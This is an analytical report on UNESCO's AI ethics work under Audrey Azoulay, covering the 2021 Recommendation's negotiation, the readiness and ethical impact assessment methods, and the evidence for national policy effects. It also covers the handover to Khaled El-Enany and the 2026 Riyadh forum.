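# What Audrey Azoulay's AI ethics work at UNESCO left behind

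## Azoulay's AI programme at UNESCO, 2017 to 2025

Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister, was Director-General of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, from November 2017 to 15 November 2025. In November 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text on how governments should regulate AI, use it and prepare for it. Azoulay's staff then began helping governments apply it, mainly through readiness assessments, studies of one country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for AI.

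UNESCO's Director-General heads its staff, the Secretariat, and can propose programmes, appoint experts, convene meetings and run whatever the member states agree to fund. Only the General Conference, the meeting of all member states held every two years, can adopt an international standard. It also votes the budget and elects the Director-General. Between its sessions a smaller group of states, the Executive Board, supervises the work. Once the General Conference has adopted a recommendation, the Secretariat cannot make a government follow it. Azoulay's programme therefore needed the member states to agree on the text together, and then needed each government's consent before anything changed in its country.

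### Azoulay's stated aims

Before she had a mandate to work on AI ethics, Azoulay made the case for UNESCO's role in an essay that the United Nations (2018) published in December 2018. She asked how to keep algorithms from infringing privacy and freedom of conscience, how to keep stereotypes out of AI programming, and who would be accountable once machines made decisions on their own. Companies, academies and governments were already calling for ethical frameworks, but she thought their efforts were poorly coordinated and feared a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics. UNESCO had produced declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics in 2005, and she called it "the natural home for debate on such ethical issues". She wrote that the debates might lead to a set of principles if member states agreed.

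By March 2019 she was less tentative, and said when opening a conference in Paris that the time was "more than ripe" to define ethical principles for AI, according to Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance*.

Near the end of her second term, Azoulay described the aim more broadly. She told a forum in Bangkok in June 2025 that UNESCO's mission was "to prepare the world for AI—and to prepare AI for the world" (Nation Thailand, *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance*, 2025). Preparing AI for the world is much harder for an agency like UNESCO, because its members are governments, not the companies that build AI systems.

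### From mandate to adoption

UNESCO's press release on the adoption, reproduced in The Living Library's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, dates the project to Azoulay's initiative in 2018. The project formally began in November 2019, when the General Conference passed 40 C/Resolution 37 at its 40th session. The resolution instructed the Director-General to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics and bring a draft to the next session, in 2021. UNESCO Uganda's *Outcomes of the 40th General Conference* lists the mandate among the 2019 session's results.

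In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions to write the first draft. They wrote it in six weeks that spring, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), and revised it after a worldwide consultation over the summer. Governments received the draft in September. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, sent comments, and the Secretariat spent January and February 2021 working them into the text.

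Governments then negotiated the text online for one week in April and one in June 2021, with about 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observers. The first week covered only a very small part of the text, so the states added three weeks of informal talks before the second. In those talks, 130 experts from 70 countries went through more than 300 amendments.

Much of the argument was over single phrases. States stopped calling access to information a right but kept the word "right" for privacy. Japan thought it too early to rule out legal personality for AI systems, but the other states kept the sentence that did so. Iran and Russia failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights. One of the smaller changes was to a clause in the experts' draft, circulated by UNESCO (2020), that ethical concerns should not hamper "innovation", which became "innovation and development"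 in the final text.

A dispute over UNESCO's assessments mattered more for what came later. Russia wanted UNESCO to offer them only "upon request" and objected that the chapter on monitoring put too much weight on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Many states disagreed, but they also pointed out that they had already written "interested Member States" into the paragraph on assessments, so UNESCO would work only with governments that wanted it to. Russia lost the argument over wording but got most of what it asked for in substance, because a government that does not want a readiness assessment will not get one.

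Gabriela Ramos, the assistant director-general for social and human sciences, whose sector ran the project, answered Russia for the Secretariat. She told the states that practical tools of this kind fell within UNESCO's mandate and had many precedents. In a brochure from UNESCO (2023), Ramos wrote that she had the honour to "spearhead this effort", under Azoulay's leadership and with a clear mandate from member states. That seems a fair account of the division of labour, though it understates the experts' role. The draft that governments began negotiating already contained all four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas of the final text. Azoulay put the subject on the agenda, chose the drafters and convened the talks, but she did not write the text and had no vote on it. In September 2021, she submitted UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021)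 to the General Conference.

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation. The text is dated 23 November 2021, a Tuesday, but UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) places the adoption on a Thursday.

Accounts also differ on how many states adopted the text. The right number is 193, which was UNESCO's membership when the General Conference adopted it. Azoulay's Bangkok speech, as Nation Thailand reported it, has 194, which was the membership when she spoke. The difference is the United States, which left UNESCO on 31 December 2018, according to ShareAmerica (2023), a US government outlet. It attended the 2021 negotiations as a non-member observer and rejoined in July 2023 as the 194th member, as PBS reported at the time. The country with the largest AI companies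 therefore had no part in the adoption. It had also stopped paying its contributions, then 22 per cent of the budget, in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine (UN News, 2023). In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again, according to Michigan Public (2025).

### What the Recommendation contains

Under the opening resolution of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states apply the text "on a voluntary basis" and each takes "appropriate steps", including new laws where its own constitutional practice requires them. Almost every provision after that uses the word "should". When journalists raised the text's voluntary status at its presentation, officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" such an agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO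 Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). Azoulay gave a more concrete answer, reported in JURIST's *UN countries adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021). She said that states were responsible for applying the text and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly on their progress.

The text begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The last of these owes something to ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. (The United Kingdom had asked during the talks where that passage came from.) Ten principles then make the values more specific:

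- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- public awareness and literacy
- governance that involves many parties and adapts over time

The eleven policy areas contain the recommended actions for governments. They cover ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Some provisions are quite specific. Governments should set out a procedure for public authorities to assess the ethical impact of their AI systems, and make sure that people can tell whether they are dealing with a machine and can ask for a human instead. In the chapters on work and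 health, UNESCO (2021) recommends looking into "safety net" programmes for workers whom employers cannot retrain, and leaving the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to humans. Other provisions are closer to general encouragement, such as the advice to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer.

The Recommendation has one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on proportionality, stating that AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) or mass surveillance. The paragraph defines neither term. UNESCO's brochure lists this as a "breakthrough provision" and describes the Recommendation as the first international instrument of its kind to contain such a provision, which may well be true. But the provision is only a recommendation, so a government that continues these practices breaks no obligation under the text.

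The chapter on monitoring is similarly loose. States should "credibly and transparently" monitor and evaluate their own AI ethics policies, according to their own conditions and structures of government. They "may wish to consider" means such as an ethics commission or an observatory. UNESCO can help by developing a readiness assessment, an ethical impact assessment and a method for judging whether AI ethics policies work, both before and after governments introduce them. The chapter sets no deadlines, no format for national reports and no consequences for states that don't report.

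### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO launched the first two of those tools in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. By mid-2025 Azoulay counted more than 70 countries as users of the readiness assessment. The Secretariat had designed it with a new group of more than 20 experts. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questionnaire and a model work plan, which UNESCO's field offices can adapt to the country and budget.

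An assessment starts when a country asks for one, or when UNESCO selects a country in consultation with its field offices. UNESCO sets up a national team, ideally with people from UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, universities, civil society and business. It also seeks high-level political backing, because the team will need ministries to cooperate. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and compiles its answers. If funds are short, one consultant may serve several countries.

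At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and everyone agrees on a timetable. The team then works through the questionnaire. A workshop halfway through deals with gaps, and UNESCO may have to go back to senior officials for data the team could not get. The team presents a draft report to a wider audience for comment at a closing workshop.

The questionnaire opens with general questions. The first is whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation, for instance through a national AI ethics commission. The rest is divided into five dimensions, each with figures to look up and questions to answer in words.

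| Dimension | Example of a question | Example of a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Does the national AI strategy include a budget for its measures? | Score on a cybersecurity index |
| Social and cultural | Is there a law or policy to reduce the digital gender gap? | Gap in internet use between men and women |
| Scientific and educational | Do any courses teach both the technical and the ethical side of AI? | Publications on AI ethics per head |
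| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's effect on the labour market? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
| Technological | Is there a policy for AI-driven cloud computing? | Share of people with access to electricity |

Many of the figures come from public databases, and UNESCO can fill those in beforehand. Written answers take more work. Most questions about a law or policy are sensibly followed by one on whether anyone has assessed its effectiveness. Otherwise, a data protection law that no one enforces would look the same as one that works. The team need not answer every question as long as it covers every category.

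The assessment produces a country report, which describes where the country stands on each dimension, and a roadmap of institutions and policies to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report on its online observatory. It does not rank countries, although the methodology allows comparisons on particular topics. According to the OECD's summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), for example, Cambodia was working on personal data and cybersecurity legislation and on AI ethics guidelines, but had no finished national AI strategy. A government can have a second assessment later to measure its progress against the roadmap.

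The obvious weakness in the arrangement is that the government under study has seats on the team, holds much of the data and helps to write the roadmap, even though the consultant should be independent. The government's involvement probably makes officials more willing to act on the result, but it also makes a harsh report less likely, and the method has no outside check to correct for this.

### The ethical impact assessment

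The companion tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), examines a single AI system rather than a country. It is mainly for officials who buy AI for governments, because UNESCO sees procurement as one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. Developers can use it too.

The assessment has two parts. In the first, the buyers describe the system, explain why the problem needs AI, assign responsibilities and plan how to consult the people it will affect. They also have to establish that the system will not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. This turns the Recommendation's one sentence on those practices into a test that a project must pass before the assessment continues. In the second part, the buyers go through the principles and record, for each one, what safeguards exist and what good or harm the system might do where they plan to use it. They should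 start at the design stage and review their answers regularly once the system is in use.

Buyers often cannot answer the technical questions because they did not build the system and may not own the data behind it. UNESCO's solution is for buyers to send those questions to bidders and, where it makes sense, count the answers when choosing a supplier. A company competing for a contract then supplies much of the evidence about its own product. UNESCO encourages but does not require governments to publish the completed assessment, which would let outsiders check the answers.

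## Readiness assessments and national policies by the end of her term

The published count of countries using the readiness assessment rose from about 50 in 2024 to more than 70 by the time Azoulay left. The counts don't separate countries that had finished an assessment from those that had just started one. There were fewer finished reports than countries counted, and few national policies can be traced to UNESCO's advice with any confidence.

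### The published counts

When UNESCO launched its report on Chile, the first for any country, it described "ongoing work with more than fifty countries". *RAM Methodology*, an article published on indicelatam.cl some time after May 2024, similarly reports that about 50 countries "are working with this methodology". But UNESCO (2024) told its Executive Board in a results report that 50 countries "have so far implemented" it.

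The 50 countries included 14 in Latin America, of which only Chile had completed its assessment, according to indicelatam.cl. Reports from Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were due in the following months. If the two sources describe roughly the same moment, at least 13 of the 50 countries were still working on their assessments, so "implemented" must include unfinished ones.

Werner (2024) reported in *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* that more than 55 countries were "now participating" by 14 November 2024. At the Global Forum in Bangkok in June 2025, Azoulay put the number above 70, while a notice for one of the forum's side events, Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes* (2025), mentions the methodology's "deployment in over 60 countries". The notice may have used an older figure.

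"Over 70" became the standard number for the rest of her term. Slides from 2025 held by SECIHTI, Mexico's science ministry, have "más de 70 RAMS" (more than 70 assessments), which suggests finished studies to readers who don't know the background. UNESCO (2025) was more careful in a paper for a UN meeting on 17 November 2025, two days after Azoulay left, describing the methodology as "currently being implemented in over 70 countries".

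El-Enany gave a higher figure in September 2026, telling AFP that UNESCO was on the ground with "plus de 80 gouvernements" (more than 80 governments) to prepare them for AI (Noovo Info, *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA*, 2026). He did not mention readiness assessments, so his figure may include governments that get other kinds of help.

The unrelated "70+" figure in ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) refers to the Group of Friends of the Recommendation, an open alliance of governments that promote the text. A government can join that group without having an assessment.

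The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, paid for assessments in 15 countries over three rounds, according to UNESCO's November 2025 paper. The third round, with six countries, was still under way. Japan paid for 24, and a European Commission project covers 18. That makes 57 countries if none appears twice, so other money must have covered the rest of the total. Funding also limited the pace. UNESCO did not fully meet its funding target for the Recommendation, which restricted the help it could give, according to its 2024 results report.

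### How many had finished

The "over 70" countries counted when Azoulay left included Laos, which had begun its assessment in January 2025 but had not yet published a report. On 27 January 2026, UNESCO (2026) announced that the report would be launched at a national workshop in Vientiane, and AI Spectrum India later covered the launch. Laos therefore took about a year, slightly longer than Chile. At that pace, most of the 15 or so countries that joined between November 2024 and June 2025 would still have been working on their assessments when Azoulay left.

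Other countries' assessments came closer to the end of Azoulay's term. Egypt launched its report in September 2025 with EU funding, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025), but Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* (2025) noted that the text was "not yet public". Uzbekistan's results were presented at UNESCO's General Conference in Samarkand, in the last weeks of her term, according to Yuldoshev's *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed*. Bangladesh had a draft by April 2025, which a library record lists as UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The web page for the UN Development Programme's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) is dated 23 November, eight days after Azoulay left, but most of the work on that report was clearly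 done during her term.

The number of finished reports cannot be calculated from these totals, but by 15 November 2025 at least eight countries had results of some kind, and only two of them had a launched report with a firm date. Chile and Egypt had launched reports, and Uzbekistan had presented results. Paraguay's study had concluded in August, according to TEDIC (2025), a Paraguayan digital rights group. UNESCO was also quoting findings from Senegal, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya.

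Four more reports probably belong on the list, but their launch dates are unclear. They cover Viet Nam (UNESCO's *Viet Nam Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*), Cambodia, Bahrain and the Maldives. The Cambodian report has 2025 in its title. Bahrain was the second Gulf state with an assessment, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain's AI readiness*. The Maldives finished before Bangladesh if the headline of plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment* is right.

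The true number is almost certainly higher than twelve. UNESCO's November 2025 paper mentions 28 assessments in African countries alone, but does not say how many were complete. Those assessments informed UNESCO's advice on the African Union's AI strategy.

More reports followed under El-Enany. India launched its report on 16 February 2026 (UNESCO, 2026), while Kazakhstan only began its assessment that May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). UNESCO could easily publish separate counts of completed and ongoing assessments, as the UN Development Programme does for its own AI assessments. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 completed and 10 under way.

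### What the assessments found

UNESCO's November 2025 paper groups the obstacles under the five dimensions of the questionnaire and gives a country example for each. The paper is about AI in science and innovation, so it probably gives more weight to data and research than a general summary would.

| Dimension | Country | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Chile | Ministries did not coordinate clearly on data quality and data sharing |
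| Social and cultural | Senegal | AI tools for farming trained on urban, French-speaking data worked poorly in rural areas |
| Scientific and educational | South Africa | 15% of people had basic computing skills, against a world average of about 44% |
| Economic | Indonesia | Research spending was 0.2% of GDP, and the country needed 9 million more technology workers by 2030 |
| Technological | Kenya | 17% of the rural population had internet access, against 44% in towns |

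Later reports describe similar problems. The assessment in Laos found unequal access to technology, weak research capacity and a lack of skills, according to AI Spectrum India.

Most of these are general development problems. A government cannot fix rural internet access with an AI ethics policy, and Kenya already knew that its villages were poorly connected. The Chilean finding is different. No international database records whether ministries share data with each other, so it took officials from several ministries to establish that. UNESCO connected the poor coordination to Chile's lack of any policy on AI and the environment and to large gaps in how the state governed its own technology. Findings like this are the best argument for the slow national process that UNESCO chose.

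### Three tests for a national policy

Whether governments acted on these findings is harder to establish than whether they received them. The methodology does not measure it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as a diagnostic process for a country, which lacks a fixed rubric for comparing the content of policies. Three tests help to judge a particular policy:

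1. Does the document name the Recommendation?
2. Does it adopt something that the assessment advised?
3. Did it create a duty, a budget or an office?

A policy could pass all three with little influence from UNESCO if the government had already planned to do the same thing, so the order of events also matters.

### Chile

Chile is UNESCO's main example and has the best evidence of any country. The country had adopted a national AI policy in 2021 and was preparing to update it. UNESCO hired Foresight, a Chilean consultancy, to run the assessment with the science ministry. A commission of several ministries answered the questionnaire, and about 300 people took part in workshops across six regions.

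The report recommended stronger laws on data protection and cybersecurity, as well as regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. It also proposed AI strategies for municipalities, a working group on AI and culture, retraining for workers, and a specialised body to oversee the national AI policy.

Chile presented its revised policy in May 2024. According to indicelatam.cl, it "incorporated all RAM recommendations". The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the recommendations had helped the government focus its update, particularly on social and cultural effects, ethical principles and transparency. On this evidence the policy passes the second test, though "all" is hard to take literally, because only Congress could pass the laws the report recommended and municipalities would have to write their own strategies. Etcheverry also had a stake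 in the assessment, since her ministry helped to run it. José Guridi, a co-founder of Foresight, was more measured. He said the assessment had coincided with the policy update and had started discussions in areas that Chile had previously overlooked.

The same month, the government sent Congress an AI bill. It combines self-regulation with rules based on the risk an AI system poses, and aims to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and consumers. Etcheverry said the bill drew on the assessment's findings and followed the Recommendation's ethical principles. That is close to passing the first test, but a minister's description is weaker evidence than a reference in the bill itself. UNESCO was probably not the only model, because the EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk.

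The bill could not pass the third test when the government introduced it, because a bill imposes no duties until Congress adopts it. In its November 2025 paper UNESCO listed what Chile had done since the assessment, and the list contains no AI law. (UNESCO was answering a question about open data, so the omission is only weak evidence about the bill's progress.)

The list does contain a cybersecurity law, which clearly passes the third test and created a National Cybersecurity Agency to oversee public and private institutions. The claim UNESCO makes about this law is its strongest about Chile and its least convincing. UNESCO's 2024 results report states that Congress passed the law "following" the assessment's recommendations and presents it as part of a "transformative change" that the assessment had catalysed.

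The only evidence for it is the sequence of events. Advice to prioritise and strengthen cybersecurity laws also suggests that Chile was already working on them.

Chile's open-data measures fit the assessment better because they address the poor coordination on data that it found. The Digital Government Secretariat has been working on a technical standard for publishing government data and a strategy for research use of public data, and it relaunched the national data portal. These measures are much less prominent than a new agency, but UNESCO's influence on them is more plausible.

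### Paraguay, Uzbekistan and Egypt

Paraguay's readiness assessment concluded in August 2025 and recommended a comprehensive law on personal data. Congress approved one that November, as TEDIC reported. Three months is very little time to draft, debate and pass a law of that size, so UNESCO's advice may have helped, but it more likely supported a bill already in progress than prompted a new one.

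Uzbekistan has the reverse problem. A presidential decree created a consultative council under the Ministry of Digital Technologies and ordered at least 100 AI projects in public administration, social services and the economy by the end of 2026. It also provides for 15 university AI laboratories and aims to attract more than $1 billion in foreign investment by 2030. The decree easily passes the third test, but Yuldoshev's account of the Samarkand presentation does not connect it to the Recommendation or to UNESCO's advice. The measures described there are mostly meant to expand the use of AI, and the government had already adopted the decree when UNESCO's expert presented the findings.

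Middle East AI News reported that the recommendations from Egypt's assessment went into the country's second national AI strategy, for 2025 to 2030. But Egypt launched that strategy in January 2025, eight months before the assessment report. The ministry in charge of AI worked on the assessment with UNESCO, so it could have used early findings. Without a public report, outsiders could not check which recommendations the strategy had adopted.

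Several other countries had not finished their AI strategies. Laos was still drafting one when it launched its report, and its technology minister, Santisouk Simmalavong, called the assessment "our strategic compass". The Maldives was still preparing an AI masterplan, and Cambodia's strategy was also unfinished. If the assessments influence those documents, the effect will appear only after Azoulay's term.

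### UNESCO's own totals

UNESCO's 2024 results report says that the Recommendation "guided over 50 countries in aligning their AI policies with ethical principles". In her preface to UNESCO's review of 2024, Azoulay wrote that the organization had helped 60 member states integrate the Recommendation's principles into laws and policies.

Neither figure comes with a list of policies or a counting method. Both are close to the number of countries using the readiness assessment at the time, so UNESCO may have counted mostly the same governments under a different description. Helping a government with a policy also does not show that the government adopted it or that the policy changed anything.

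According to the results report, the work "is shaping" AI policies in Chile, Senegal, Morocco and Brazil. These are the four countries where the McGovern Foundation paid for the first round of assessments. UNESCO describes Chile's results in some detail but gives no comparable account of a changed law or policy in the other three.

### Governments' own reports

The regular progress reports that Azoulay had promised to request from states could have provided better evidence, because they would have come directly from governments, including those that never asked for an assessment.

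It is unclear how many governments have reported on the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. By June 2025, 77 countries had submitted national reports on another 2021 UNESCO recommendation, on open science, according to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025). No comparable figure has been found for the AI recommendation. The readiness assessments cannot replace those reports, because they cover only governments that agreed to take part and usually describe a country before it has had time to act on the assessment's advice.

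## The bodies she left and the first year under Khaled El-Enany

Azoulay left El-Enany forums, networks and centres to help governments apply the Recommendation. In his first year, the Global Forum met again and readiness assessments continued, but it is much less clear what most of the networks did. UNESCO was also reorganising the staff who run its AI work and preparing for the United States to leave.

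### The bodies in place in November 2025

| Body | Start | Task | Host or funder | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Forum on the Ethics of AI | December 2022, Prague | Bring governments and experts together to compare how they apply the Recommendation | UNESCO and a new host country each time | Fourth forum, Riyadh, September |
| Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory | February 2024, at the second forum, in Slovenia | Publish country reports and other material online | UNESCO, with outside research partners | New country reports |
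| AI Ethics Experts Without Borders | By early 2024 | Supply specialists to governments | UNESCO | Unclear |
| Women4Ethical AI | By early 2024 | Promote women's equal part in designing and governing AI | UNESCO | Unclear |
| Business Council for Ethics of AI | By early 2024 | Help companies in Latin America apply the Recommendation | UNESCO, with Microsoft and Telefónica as co-chairs | Unclear |
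| International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) | November 2023, when the General Conference approved it | Research and training on AI ethics | Saudi Arabia | Co-host of the Riyadh forum |
| Network of AI supervisory authorities | June 2025, Bangkok | Let regulators exchange methods | UNESCO | Unclear |
| Network of civil society and academia | June 2025, Bangkok | Involve outside groups and researchers in applying the Recommendation | UNESCO | Unclear |

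Five of the eight bodies have no well-documented activity in 2026, so their existence alone is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Those marked "unclear" may still be working, since a network of experts can advise ministries for a year without making news.

The network of supervisory authorities probably has the best chance of changing how companies behave, because many of its members can investigate or fine companies under national law. The other bodies can only advise, publish or persuade. But the network was less than five months old when Azoulay left, and regulators would still need their own governments' laws to act.

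The business council, UNESCO's main attempt to reach companies directly, is a regional body. At the forum in Slovenia in February 2024, eight firms and industry bodies, including Microsoft, Lenovo, Mastercard and Salesforce, also signed a commitment to apply the Recommendation's principles. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign, so the commitment did not cover most of the companies that build the most capable models. It also placed no legal duty on those that signed.

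The Global Forum has been the most regular of these activities. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a platform for advancing the Recommendation in all member states and sharing experience between regions. IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* reports that UNESCO published the papers from the Bangkok forum as official proceedings, with prizes for the best.

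### The formal status of the Riyadh centre

ICAIRE is a category 2 centre, a status UNESCO's General Conference gave it in November 2023. UNESCO describes such centres as "under the auspices of UNESCO", and UNA's *UNESCO selects Saudi Arabia to host the most important* (2026) uses that phrase for ICAIRE. ICAIRE is not a UNESCO office, although its name often appears beside UNESCO's. IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia, also describes itself as under the auspices of UNESCO.

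A category 1 institute is legally part of UNESCO. A category 2 centre belongs to its host country, which normally pays for it, and works with UNESCO under an agreement for a limited period. UNESCO gets a partner at little cost to its budget, and the host government can use UNESCO's name while keeping most of the control over the centre.

ICAIRE has especially close ties to its host government. Its board chair, Abdullah Alghamdi, is also president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, the state agency in charge of AI policy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). The centre may do useful research and training, but it is not an independent check on how Saudi Arabia uses AI.

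### The handover

The General Conference, meeting in Samarkand, elected El-Enany on 6 November 2025 with 172 of 174 votes, according to ArtDependence's *Khaled El-Enany elected Director-General of UNESCO* (2025). He took office on 15 November. He is an Egyptologist who had taught at Helwan University for more than 30 years and run two of Cairo's major museums. Smedley (2025), writing for the UK's national commission for UNESCO, noted that he was the first Arab and the second African to lead the organisation. He had also been Egypt's minister of antiquities and then of tourism and antiquities.

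El-Enany campaigned on the slogan "UNESCO for the People", according to ITU's *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany*. His plans for heritage included using AI, satellites and early-warning systems to monitor threatened sites in real time, because UNESCO too often intervened only after the damage was done, according to The Egyptian Gazette's *El-Enany dreams of a UNESCO that unites, gives hope to every one*. This plan concerned the practical use of AI rather than its regulation, which Azoulay had made one of her main themes.

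He has since given AI much more attention. Whatever he had planned, the subject had become too prominent for a Director-General to leave to his staff. According to Noovo Info, he told AFP in September 2026 that AI and the sciences had accounted for most of his speeches, travel and conferences in his first ten months.

### The neurotechnology Recommendation

The day before the election, the same General Conference adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Neurotechnology means devices and methods that measure or alter nervous system activity, from brain implants for paralysed patients to headbands marketed as concentration trackers. The health chapter of the 2021 Recommendation had already asked governments to consider the ethics of AI in brain-computer interfaces.

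UNESCO followed almost the same procedure as it had for AI. The General Conference gave the mandate in 2023 and adopted the text at its next session. In between, Azoulay appointed a group of experts to write a draft, the Secretariat consulted the public, and governments negotiated the wording. Like the AI text, it is non-binding.

The neurotechnology text covers a narrower range of products than the AI Recommendation, which applies to almost every use of a general technology, and can therefore be more specific. It calls for particular care with data from the brain and nervous system, advises against non-therapeutic use on children, and warns employers against using such devices to monitor workers' productivity.

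The neurotechnology Recommendation also came earlier in the life of its industry than the AI one did. Governments were already using AI widely when they adopted the 2021 text, while few people own a device that reads brain signals. Legislators acting on the new text therefore have fewer established products and interests to contend with. This advantage matters only if governments use it, and the first practical tools for the AI Recommendation came more than a year after its adoption. Azoulay left ten days after the neurotechnology text was adopted, so applying it fell entirely to El-Enany.

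### The forum in Riyadh

The fourth Global Forum took place in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026, with about 1,200 participants, more than 100 speakers and over 30 sessions. A week earlier, El-Enany had praised Saudi Arabia's efforts on ethical AI, according to Ajel News' *UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI* (2026). Speaking for UNESCO at the opening ceremony, his deputy, Åsa Regnér, said that AI governance "struggles to keep pace" with the technology and that the forum would look for ways to turn principles into practice, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

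In his speech, Alghamdi said that Saudi Arabia had adopted a personal data protection law in 2021 and AI ethics principles in 2022, which he described as consistent with the Recommendation. In 2026 it had added a national framework for managing AI risks and a set of AI ethics labels. He said that a national programme had taught the basics of AI to more than a million people, according to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026).

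UNESCO could have influenced some of these measures more than others. The data protection law dates from September 2021, two months before the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. The ethics principles came later and could well have drawn on it. But a host's statement that its principles agree with UNESCO's does not show that UNESCO's text shaped them, or that they changed how Saudi agencies use AI.

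More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum. Its main product was a joint statement, issued after a closed ministerial meeting that Alghamdi and Regnér co-chaired on 15 September. The statement came from Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, and does not commit the other governments at the forum. Alghamdi headed one of the three issuers and represented another.

The statement calls the 2021 Recommendation a common framework and urges governments to keep relying on it. It asks UNESCO to help member states more with national AI strategies that suit their circumstances, languages and cultures. It also calls for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and for narrowing gaps in access to AI infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). That account mentions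 no deadline, new money or method for checking what governments do.

The statement shows continuity. A year after Azoulay's last forum, her successor's deputy was still presenting the Recommendation as the basis for UNESCO's work on AI, and no one seems to have proposed replacing it. But the request for more help with national strategies is for the kind of help UNESCO had been offering governments since 2022.

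Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), told the opening session that people were increasingly worried about AI safety and control over growing capabilities. He also mentioned the future of jobs and the effects of data centres on energy, water and the environment. The 2021 Recommendation covers the environment and work at some length, but has much less on highly capable systems that their developers may not be able to control.

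### El-Enany's offer to moderate

El-Enany raised that worry in his AFP interview, published the day after the forum closed. He said there was a risk of AI getting "out of control" if no one intervened, but he also called it an extraordinary tool that needed ethical, inclusive and fair governance. AFP connected his remarks to recent incidents and to warnings from researchers and industry leaders.

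UNESCO's readiness and ethical impact assessments were not designed to test whether a company can control its most advanced model before releasing it, and UNESCO cannot require a company to take such a test.

El-Enany instead offered to make UNESCO "a true moderator in this global debate", in the translation given by Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). He based the offer on UNESCO's expertise and its links with universities, civil society and companies. Azoulay made a similar case in 2018, when she called UNESCO the natural home for debate on AI ethics, but she was asking for a mandate to write the principles that UNESCO now has.

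El-Enany seemed aware of the limits of what he had inherited. He told AFP "Il ne faut pas s'arrêter aux textes" (we must not stop at texts) and pointed to UNESCO's work with more than 80 governments. He had also found that all member states want AI, but not all take part in making it. He added that UNESCO's leadership speaks directly with the world's largest AI companies, but he did not say which ones or what they had agreed to do.

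A moderator also needs the main parties to accept it, and the United States is about to leave UNESCO. Another UN agency, the ITU, also convenes discussions on AI, and El-Enany himself sits on a commission connected with its AI for Good programme. Lynn Meskell, an anthropologist who has written a book about UNESCO, describes it as "hostage to its member states" and thinks it now avoids sensitive issues. Her main example is Gaza rather than AI, but the same caution would make it harder for UNESCO to moderate a debate about the conduct of powerful governments and companies.

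### The pope's visit

El-Enany invited Pope Leo XIV to UNESCO in December 2025, within weeks of taking office, and visited him at the Vatican in June 2026. Between the invitation and the visit, the pope published an encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which called for people to "disarm" AI so that it could not dominate them. El-Enany called the pope an "indispensable partner" on AI.

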